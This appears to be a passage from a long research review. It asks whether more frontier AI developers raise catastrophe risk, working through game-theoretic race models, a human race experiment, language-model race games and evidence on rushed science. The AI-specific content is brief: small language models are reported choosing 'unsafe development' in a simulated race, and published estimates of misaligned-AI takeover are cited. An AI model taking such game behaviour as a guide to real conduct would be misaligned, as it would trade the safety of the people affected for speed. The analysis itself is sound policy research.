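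Subsidising one developer works differently from making compute cheap for all. In the same study, making one developer's compute cheap enough can push the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus its spending on safety. A modest subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, because the developer uses it to improve performance while the race is still close. A government that backs the company it considers most responsible could therefore increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. They find that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes disaster more likely.

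### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches an even bleaker conclusion about racing at a loss. Two identical players, whom he treats as states such as the US and China, are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. Its AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a fraction S and the leader the rest. An unsafe one costs each of them D. The payoffs are

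Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan then asks when a player would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when we compare them. Leading is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects to profit only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. If V is above the first threshold but below the second, both players want to deploy first even though the one who does so expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

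Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, each player loses 100 in a disaster, deployment costs 10 and the follower gets nothing. The suicide region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. If V is 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20, so both would rather lead, even at an expected loss. A worse disaster widens the suicide region. If each player would lose 200 instead, the upper limit rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

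The subtraction is correct, but it compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now at the same risk, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Suppose that if one player holds back, the other deploys with probability p, and that neither gains or loses anything if neither deploys. In the example, holding back then means an average loss of 20p, so deploying is better only if p is above 70 percent. If the loss from the disaster is 200, p must be above 85 percent. The size of the disaster therefore matters whenever the rival might not deploy. Tan says that his model describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. His result is much more convincing for the last days of such a race than for the years before it.

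The loss doesn't cancel in the simplified model either, because a firm can reduce the risk from its own AGI by slowing down. If doom is ten times as bad as the prize is good, five firms become far more careful, cutting their speed share from 27.3 percent to 5 percent. They still race, though, and at a larger expected loss of 0.31V when AGI arrives.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* goes further and finds that a high enough shared risk rules out racing, whatever a firm's rival does. When the leading firm in that model pauses, safety research starts to catch up with it. Even a rival that never slows down needs time to catch up too, so everyone, including the leader, is safer for a while. Above a certain level of risk, a brief pause is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't give a player this period of greater safety.

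Tan also argues that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, won't stop the race. They might persuade players that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect the decision to deploy. He allows an exception for a warning shot that leads to new rules, such as making the deployer liable or sharing the prize. But even without new rules, a warning shot could make players wait in Tan's own model if it lowered their estimate of π, the probability that AGI is safe. That estimate affects the decision because an unsafe AGI brings its owner no prize. If it fell from 80 to 40 percent in the example, the lowest V at which players would deploy would double to 25. An accident seems more likely to change beliefs about how often AI systems fail than about how bad extinction would be.

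Tan acknowledges that his model has only two players, who learn about safety at the same fixed rate and suffer equally from a disaster. He expects the cancellation to hold with more players, since the loss would still appear in everyone's payoff. Unequal losses are a more serious problem, because if the leader would suffer more than the follower, part of the loss would not cancel and would give the leader a reason to wait.

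### Warning of catastrophe while building AGI

According to the Harris School's account, firms' willingness to race even when they expect to lose by it helps explain why some AI leaders invest billions in AGI while warning about catastrophe and calling for regulation. The warnings continued in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

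But a leader can warn of a catastrophe and still expect to gain from AGI. In a race among five firms where d = 1, a leader who puts the conditional risk at 5 percent expects a gain of 0.14V when AGI arrives, while one who puts it at 25 percent expects a loss of 0.10V. The break-even risk is about 17 percent, and the estimates that Gan collects fall on both sides of it. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and one estimate for a takeoff with almost no safety effort is 75 percent. These estimates are for different things, so the range exaggerates the disagreement, but an AI leader could sincerely hold a view near the bottom of it. A 5 percent chance of killing everyone is worth warning about, but it's low enough that building AGI may look worthwhile to someone who thinks the benefits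 are enormous. It wouldn't look worthwhile to someone who considers doom ten times as bad as winning is good, because that person would break even at 2 percent.

Leaders may also believe that their own company is safer than its rivals. Tan calls the resulting incentive to deploy first a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two chances of success. If each player in his example believes that its own AGI would be safe 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent, the premium is 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so each would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. With these beliefs, a worse disaster makes both hurry more, even though they can't both be right about who is safer. Tan sees this belief in Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and in Musk's reasons for founding xAI.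 He also includes Altman, but the argument of Altman's that he cites, that US-led AGI is a hedge against authoritarian alternatives, is mostly about who controls AGI.

Governments might reason similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That is a guess about their behavior, but it shows how fear of losing to a particular rival can have the same effect as a large prize.

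Firms' support for a common slowdown doesn't show which explanation is right, because five firms that expect to lose and two firms that expect to gain would both be better off slowing down together. The two firms would choose to go from 22.1 to 10.8 percent. Firms' views on a permanent ban on AGI would be better evidence. A leader who expects to lose from the race should prefer a ban that binds everyone to the race as it is, while one who expects to gain should oppose the ban, even if they sound worried.

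## Do other models agree that more developers mean more risk?

Most models agree that it does. In older models of patent races, more firms bring an invention sooner, and in models of AI races they usually also make disaster more likely. But in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from adding a second developer, and that adding more usually reduces it. Polborn is also one of the three economists who derived the fixed-pool result, so the disagreement comes from the two models' assumptions.

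### Patent races

In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to succeed gets the patent while the others get nothing. Glenn Loury published a well-known model of such a race in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde revised it in 1980. In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start, whereas in Lee and Wilde's they pay as they go and stop when someone wins.

For example, suppose the patent is worth 1 and firms discount the future at 10 percent per period. A firm that wants an arrival rate of x must pay x²/2, either once at the start or in every period until the race ends.

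| Number of firms | Each firm's rate, paying up front | Industry's rate, paying up front | Each firm's rate, paying as it goes | Industry's rate, paying as it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1.96 | 0.89 | 4.46 |

More firms bring the invention sooner, whether they pay for research up front or as they go. But as rivals join, each firm puts in less effort if it pays up front and more if it pays as it goes. More rivals make any one firm less likely to win, which discourages effort. They also end the race sooner, which reduces what a firm expects to spend if it pays as it goes, but saves nothing if it pays up front. The disagreement about AGI depends on a similar point, with the harm from a catastrophe in place of the cost of research.

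Patent races support only part of the case against fragmentation. They contain no catastrophe, and each new firm brings its own money.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) adds the possibility of catastrophe. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

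A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by skimping on safety.

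In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

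Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and teams that know everyone's (public information). The values in the table come from their formulas with e = 1.

| Number of teams | No information, μ = 1 | Private, μ = 1 | Public, μ = 1 | No information, μ = 8 | Private, μ = 8 | Public, μ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
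| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% | 0% | 1.6% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 91% | 20% | 27.3% | 44.0% |

With public information, the leading team takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second. The gap between the top two tends to shrink as the number of teams grows, so the leader has to take more risk.

Adding a team can lower the risk when teams have private information, meaning that each knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is weak takes risks that a strong team doesn't need to take, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. When capability matters a lot (μ = 8), going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 2.1 to 1.3 percent. But each team also takes fewer precautions at any given capability when it has more rivals. With ten teams, this second effect far outweighs the first, and the risk is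 27.3 percent.

New teams in this model bring their own resources. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets capability as how fast a firm could build the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. We can approximate a fixed pool of resources by making five teams share the capability that two teams had, which lowers μ from 8 to 3.2. The risk is then 46.7 percent instead of 1.6 percent with private information, and 52.3 percent instead of 26.5 percent with public information. So the one case in which extra teams reduced the risk depends on those teams adding resources.

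The results also depend heavily on enmity. If the disaster is human extinction, e = 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as extinction, and few people would. With no information, the risk depends on e multiplied by the number of teams, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.3 are no more dangerous than three with an enmity of 1. If e is 0.1 and μ is 1, there is no risk until there are more than ten teams.

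### Gan's numbers for two, three and four labs

Gan models the labs during a takeoff period. At full speed, it lasts 18 months. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because better AI speeds up research. Danger comes both from using a system of a given capability, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both risks.

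Slowing down gives a lab more time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but the lab also spends longer at each level. The "value of a month" is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed in the main scenario, it is 8.3 percent, or 0.083. The total hazard in that case is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so one more month of delay would lower the chance to about 73 percent.

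Each lab compares this value with what the month would cost it. If the lab speeds up by a month, it receives its payoff sooner, which is worth the discount rate r. It also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start helps. But since the lab is only one of N sources of danger, speeding up adds only 1/N of the hazard that the whole industry would add by doing the same. Setting the gain equal to the harm and multiplying by N gives the hurdle, the value that a month of delay must reach before the lab accepts it:

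Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If the same rule applied to every lab, the hurdle would be only r, because one of them would win the prize no matter how fast they all went. Without such a rule, the hazard externality adds (N − 1)r to the hurdle, and the contest effect adds κ(N − 1)π.

In the scenario with three labs, r is 0.25 percent a month. κ is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The prize is worth three times each lab's existing business, which makes π one half.

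| Number of labs | Nr (per month) | Contest effect (per month) | Hurdle (per month) | Share of compute for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 95% | 81% |

The risk stops rising at four labs only because each lab is then putting 95 percent of its compute into capability research, the most it can with safety research fixed at 5 percent. A single lab would face a hurdle of only r, and its risk would be about 6 percent, the same as under a common rule.

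### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Three racing labs face a 75 percent risk, 69 percentage points more than under a common rule. Gan divides this gap between the contest effect and the hazard externality by removing one at a time. If the prize no longer depends on speed, labs put only 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research and the risk falls to 12 percent. Measured this way, the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the gap.

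The result changes if the hazard externality is removed first. If each lab counts all the harm its speed does to the industry but still competes for the prize, it puts 3.1 percent into research, and the risk falls to 33 percent. This closes 61 percent of the gap, and removing the contest as well closes the remaining 39 percent.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between racing and a common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
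| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its chances. Neither force alone comes close to producing the 50 percent research share.

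So the contest is, on average, the larger cause at the higher risk and the smaller cause at the lower one. It is therefore hard to say how much a policy would achieve by reducing only the value of winning, even if everyone accepted the rest of the model.

The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, not from measurements of real labs. Gan assumes the value of the prize and picks κ to make three labs choose a research share of 50 percent, so the model doesn't predict that share. In some plausible cases, no value of κ produces it. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent are below that threshold.

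Gan's model has a separate problem with the number of labs. Each lab keeps its own compute when another joins, so going from two labs to three increases the industry's total compute by half. But Gan divides the same hazard among however many labs there are, so a third lab raises the risk only by making all three hurry more.

Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab carries a fixed hazard, so going from three labs to four raises the total by a third. The contest part of the hurdle is then 6.75 percent a month for two labs, 7.5 for three, 7.2 for four and 6.75 for five. Each lab's incentive to hurry is strongest with three labs, but the total risk keeps rising up to five, the largest number for which Gan calculates it.

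### Polborn's case for more than two developers

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The danger either existed or didn't, but nobody could be certain which before the test. Polborn uses this example to introduce a model in which developers of a dangerous technology don't know how far they can safely go.

Each of N developers chooses a level x, with a higher x meaning less restraint on its technology. For AI, x could be how much the system may do without human approval. If any developer's x reaches an unknown threshold, which is the same for all of them, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the least restrained developer, and it equals F(x) at that developer's level, where F(x) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than x.

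If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins a prize with probability x_i^α / Σ x_j^α. A less restrained technology is therefore more likely to win, and a larger α increases its advantage. Each developer's payoff is π if it wins, 0 if it loses, and −1 if there is a catastrophe, so π is the prize divided by the loss from catastrophe (π means something else in Gan's model).

A developer that shows more restraint than its least restrained rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore reduces its restraint to match that rival's, and in equilibrium all developers choose the same level. The developer with the largest π, which is the most willing to risk a catastrophe for the prize, determines how low that level can be.

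Suppose this developer considers loosening its restraints by 1 percent more than the others. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and winning is worth π. But the chance of survival falls by ε percent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1 plus the π/N it expected from the contest. So it holds back only if

απ(N − 1)/N² ≤ ε(1 + π/N)

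A lone developer has no rivals, so it chooses a completely safe level. With two developers, the left side is positive and both take risks. As N rises further, (N − 1)/N² falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a small push is less likely to decide who wins. When π is small, the harm from a catastrophe hardly changes as N rises. Polborn explains that a developer's own death is just as bad for it however many others die. Beyond two developers, more rivals therefore make each developer more careful.

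This needs a small prize. Dividing the gain by the harm gives απ(N − 1)/(N² + πN), which is largest when

N = 1 + √(1 + π)

The most dangerous number of developers is therefore always above two if fractions are allowed, but among whole numbers it is two until π exceeds 1, when it becomes three. If the prize is worth eight times the loss, it is four. Polborn considers a π below 1 a mild assumption, because someone with a π of 1 would accept a coin flip between winning the prize and causing the catastrophe, and he thinks almost everybody would refuse it.

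He may be right about people who count their own lives among the losses. But Gan counts only the loss of a lab's business, and the prize in that scenario is worth three times as much as the business (π = 3). At that value, the worst number of developers in Polborn's model is three.

### How strong is the effect?

Polborn gives an example in which the risk rises linearly with x and the prize is worth a tenth of the loss. If α is 3, the risk is 6.7 percent with two developers, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. If α is 30, which makes small advantages much more decisive, the risk with two developers is 41.7 percent, even though the prize is still only a tenth of the loss.

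These figures overstate how much extra developers help, because they come from the condition above, which rules out gains from small pushes but not from large ones. With ten developers and α = 30, the condition gives a risk of 21.1 percent. But if one developer loosened its restraints by 10 percent, the risk would rise to 23.2 percent and that developer's chance of winning would rise from 10 to 66 percent, so it would gain. The third column shows the lowest risk at which no developer gains from a push of any size.

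| Number of developers | Risk if only small pushes count (α = 30) | Risk if large pushes count too (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 34.4% |

In this example, more developers still mean more risk, but most of the benefit of having fewer developers disappears. Polborn himself shows that all developers drop their restraints entirely if α is high enough.

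Polborn raises N while keeping the most reckless developer's π the same, but a larger field is also more likely to include someone very reckless. If two developers each have a π of 0.1, the risk is 6.7 percent. If a third with a π of 1 joins them, the risk rises to 33 percent, because the careful developers match the reckless one. How reckless the next developer is could therefore matter more than how many developers there are.

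All these figures also describe the safest equilibrium. Everyone dropping all restraint is always an equilibrium too, because no developer can make the world safer by being careful alone. Polborn follows an earlier argument that people would naturally settle on the best outcome, and he notes that they would reach it if they moved one after another. This seems more plausible for two developers who watch each other closely than for ten.

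### Why the models disagree

In both Polborn's model and a race to be first, a developer's gain from pushing slightly harder shrinks as (N − 1)/N² as the number of developers, N, grows. The models differ in what happens to the harm.

In the simplified race model, only the winner's carelessness matters, so as the number of developers, N, grows, the harm from a developer's own push shrinks as 1/N and the ratio of gain to harm rises. In Polborn's model, the developer that pushes furthest sets the risk for everyone whether or not it wins, so the harm from its push doesn't shrink as N grows, and the ratio falls.

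| Number of developers | Gain from a small push | Harm if only the winner matters | Gain divided by harm, only the winner matters | Gain divided by harm, any developer can cause doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Gan's two versions show that the answer can depend on whether each lab's hazard shrinks as the number of labs, N, grows. In the main version, each lab's hazard shrinks as 1/N, and more labs make each lab hurry more. When each lab's hazard is fixed, the contest part of the hurdle is proportional to the same expression as in Polborn's model, (N − 1)/(N² + πN), if π stands for the prize divided by a lab's existing business. The contest part therefore peaks at three labs when the prize is worth three times the business.

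Yet total risk still rises in that version, because Gan adds up the danger from every lab. Polborn instead uses one threshold for everyone, so a second system with the same restraints adds no danger. This would make sense if all the systems had the same flaw, but if they could fail in different ways, each additional system would add risk.

We can test this by giving each developer in Polborn's model its own independent threshold. With π = 0.1 and α = 1, developers become more careful as their number grows, as Polborn predicts. Each chooses a risk of 2.3 percent when there are two developers and 0.9 percent when there are ten. But the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe still rises, from 4.6 percent with two developers to 7.5 percent with five and 8.5 percent with ten.

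His result therefore depends on two conditions besides a small prize. A developer must be able to cause a catastrophe without winning, and the developers' systems must be likely to fail together. The first condition seems plausible while the leading models are only weeks apart, because several companies would have dangerous systems at about the same time. The second is partly met, because developers use similar methods but train their models separately and give them different safeguards. If either condition fails, more developers mean more total risk in these examples.

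### When firms can wait and learn

Choi and colleagues model two firms that each choose when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. A first-period release reveals whether the system is safe, and an unsafe system can still be withdrawn. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other releases later.

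Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and that a safe system earns 1 per period while an unsafe one loses 1. An early release then loses 0.1 on average. If private tests detect every unsafe system, the two firms are jointly better off waiting. Now suppose the first firm to release would keep 90 percent of the market. If the systems are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, the head start is worth 0.18, which is more than the expected loss, so both firms release early. If their safety is independent, the head start is worth only 0.08, because the rival's system may well be unsafe and leave nobody to compete with. Two outcomes are then stable: both firms wait, or both release early because neither wants to be second.

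So similar systems strengthen the race in this model, while in Polborn's model a shared threshold allows extra developers to reduce risk. Making AI systems more alike could therefore lead firms to release them sooner but reduce the danger each additional developer adds.

Poor tests can produce the reverse problem, where competition makes firms slower to release than they would be if they coordinated. Suppose two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and tests catch 75 percent of unsafe ones. The first to release keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release early, each expects to earn 0.10. But a firm that waits while the other goes first expects 0.16, because it learns from the other's release whether the systems are safe. A firm that goes first alone expects only 0.04, so both wait, and each expects about 0.07.

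This is too slow only when judged by the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough and both periods matter equally, neither firm should release early. Learning from the first release also requires surviving it and being able to withdraw it, so the argument applies only to accidents short of doom. And since the model has only two firms, it compares competition with coordination and can't be used to predict the effect of adding a third firm.

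The table summarises what each model assumes and what it finds.

| Model | What a new developer brings | What determines the danger | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing new, because the pool is fixed | How firms divide resources between speed and safety | AGI comes sooner and conditional risk rises |
| Loury; Lee and Wilde | Its own research money | No danger in the model | The invention comes sooner |
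| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own capability | The winner's precautions | Risk usually rises, but can fall at first if teams know only their own capability |
| Gan, main version | Its own compute, but no extra hazard | Average hazard across labs | Risk rises until labs reach the limit on research |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | Its own compute and its own hazard | Total hazard of all labs | Total risk rises up to five labs, though each lab may slow down |
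| Polborn | Its own technology | The least restrained developer | A second developer creates the risk, and further ones reduce it if the prize is smaller than the loss |
| Choi and colleagues | Not studied (two firms only) | Whether each released system is safe | Not studied, but competition can make release too early or too late |

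## What evidence is there outside the models?

No published study appears to isolate how the number of AI developers affects safety effort. Such a study would have to compare industries with different numbers of developers but similar chips, staff and money. There is only one frontier AI industry, its resources have grown as developers joined, and developers don't publish comparable figures on safety spending. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the direct evidence on racing and safety as limited. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of responsible development, but doesn't measure this effect.

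The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from laboratory games, scientific research, banking and the conduct of AI developers themselves.

### People racing for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to run an imaginary company in a technology race. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and usually earned more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

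A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had chosen it in every round, and half as high for one who had chosen it in half the rounds.

The table shows what players could expect to earn in a nine-round race under these rules, and how often the 338 people in the main analysis chose unsafe development after the first round.

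| Maximum setback risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always safe against an unsafe rival | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 5 points | 109 points | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 5 points | 49 points | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 5 points | 12 points | 56.4% |

In the riskiest treatment, two players who always chose safe development would each expect 59 points, while two who never did would each expect only 7. People still chose unsafe development more than half the time. Much of the temptation comes from how much a player can gain from a single unsafe choice. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even in this treatment, and wins the whole prize instead of half. The player can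 therefore expect about 99 points. If both players reason this way, they can end up in a race that leaves everyone worse off.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. People did take more risks in a 10 percent treatment added later. However, the researchers ran the three treatments one after another on different groups. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the gap may partly reflect who took part. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the analysis showed no clear effect of the risk level.

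The evidence only partly supports the title's claim about falling behind. When both players had just chosen safety, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a third in one version of the analysis, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another. Among players who had just taken a risk themselves, those ahead were estimated to be more likely to take another. A simpler analysis that pooled all these situations also found slightly more risk-taking among players ahead.

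The rival's last move was a steadier predictor. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so. But Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, put the increase at only about a third, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these results come from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause.

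A more basic limit, for the question of fragmentation, is that every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with two rivals or none. A setback also hurt only the winner of the race, whereas an AGI catastrophe would harm the losers too.

Two other experiments come closer on these two points, though neither is about AI. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, found that people who faced a competitor gathered less information before answering, and were less accurate, than people who didn't. Garcia and Tor (2009), in *The N-Effect*, asked students to finish a short quiz quickly without losing accuracy, and offered a prize to the fastest fifth. Students who believed they had 10 competitors finished faster than those who believed they had 100, although the share of winners was the same. A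 quiz is very far from a race to AGI, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always hurry more when they have more competitors.

### Language models in larger races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race and extended it to groups of three to five players. For the larger groups, they used two small OpenAI models, and the players in each race were all copies of one model. The table shows how often the models chose unsafe development, averaged over the three risk levels.

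| Model | 2 players (separate runs) | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14.0% | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54.7% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model's risk-taking rose or fell steadily from three players to five. GPT-5.4-nano took far more risks with three players than with two, but the two-player races came from separate runs that Pham and colleagues didn't match to the others. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size from three to five.

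Adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone chose safety, each player earned 1 point a round in a two-player race, a third of a point with three players and nothing with four, and lost 0.2 points with five. Any extra risk-taking in larger groups could therefore be a response to the lower payoff for safety rather than to the number of rivals. The instructions also got longer with more players, and Pham and colleagues say they can't separate these effects.

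The models may not have understood the game well enough to be racing at all. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent.

Small changes to the instructions affected the rate of unsafe choices much more than the number of players did. When the instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Going from three to five players never changed it by more than 11 points. These races are therefore better evidence of how models respond to a prompt than of how companies respond to rivals.

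### Rushed science

Some evidence comes from working scientists. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually want to publish first. Journals generally require them to deposit each structure in a public database, which records dates and objective measures of how well the structure fits the experimental data. These records let Hill and Stein measure both speed and quality, which is rarely possible in other fields.

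Hill and Stein counted a protein as part of a race if separate teams were working on its structure at the same time. This misses races that scientists feared but that never happened, so they also estimated each protein's "potential", the number of citations a scientist could expect from solving its structure. They predicted this from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

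They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The main results cover about 16,000 structures.

| Outcome | High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, or 11% |
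| Quality of the structure | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A drop of 0.7 standard deviations would take an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile for quality.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, in case important proteins are harder to solve, and the difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose the most prestigious ones. The same scientist's work was worse on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

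The most convincing check uses publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to map many proteins and which publish papers on only about a fifth of them. They have much less reason to worry about being first. If the difficulty of important proteins explained the results, the quality of these groups' work on them should drop as much as other scientists' does. Hill and Stein found a smaller drop, and these groups spent slightly more time on important proteins than on others.

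Finally, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment on researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imagined project seemed. Researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks on more competitive projects. Together, these tests are fairly strong evidence that competition causes rushed work, though the survey measures only what scientists say they would do.

This supports the assumption that people trade quality for speed when a rival might finish first. It is weaker evidence about fragmentation, because a protein with high potential brings both a bigger reward and a greater chance of a rival. The study also mostly compares more and less competitive projects, and doesn't estimate what happens as the number of teams rises from three to ten.

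High-potential proteins were only slightly more likely to have teams racing each other, but the work on them was of much lower quality. If competition explains most of that drop, scientists must be reacting to rivals who might exist, since most high-potential proteins had no competing team in the data. For AI, this suggests that merging two known developers might not slow the merged company much if it still feared a secret project or a new entrant.

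Scientists who lose a race to publish still get much of the credit. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Scientists rush anyway, so sharing the profits from AGI more evenly might reduce the pressure to rush without removing it.

Rushing has very different consequences in science and in AGI development, however. Other scientists later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A careless scientist can leave a mistake for someone else to fix, which isn't possible after an existential catastrophe. A developer that believed in that danger would have a much stronger reason to be careful than a scientist does.

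### The long argument about banks

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks more reckless. Banking is a useful comparison because the number of banks varies between places and over time, and because a failing bank can hurt people who had no say in its decisions.

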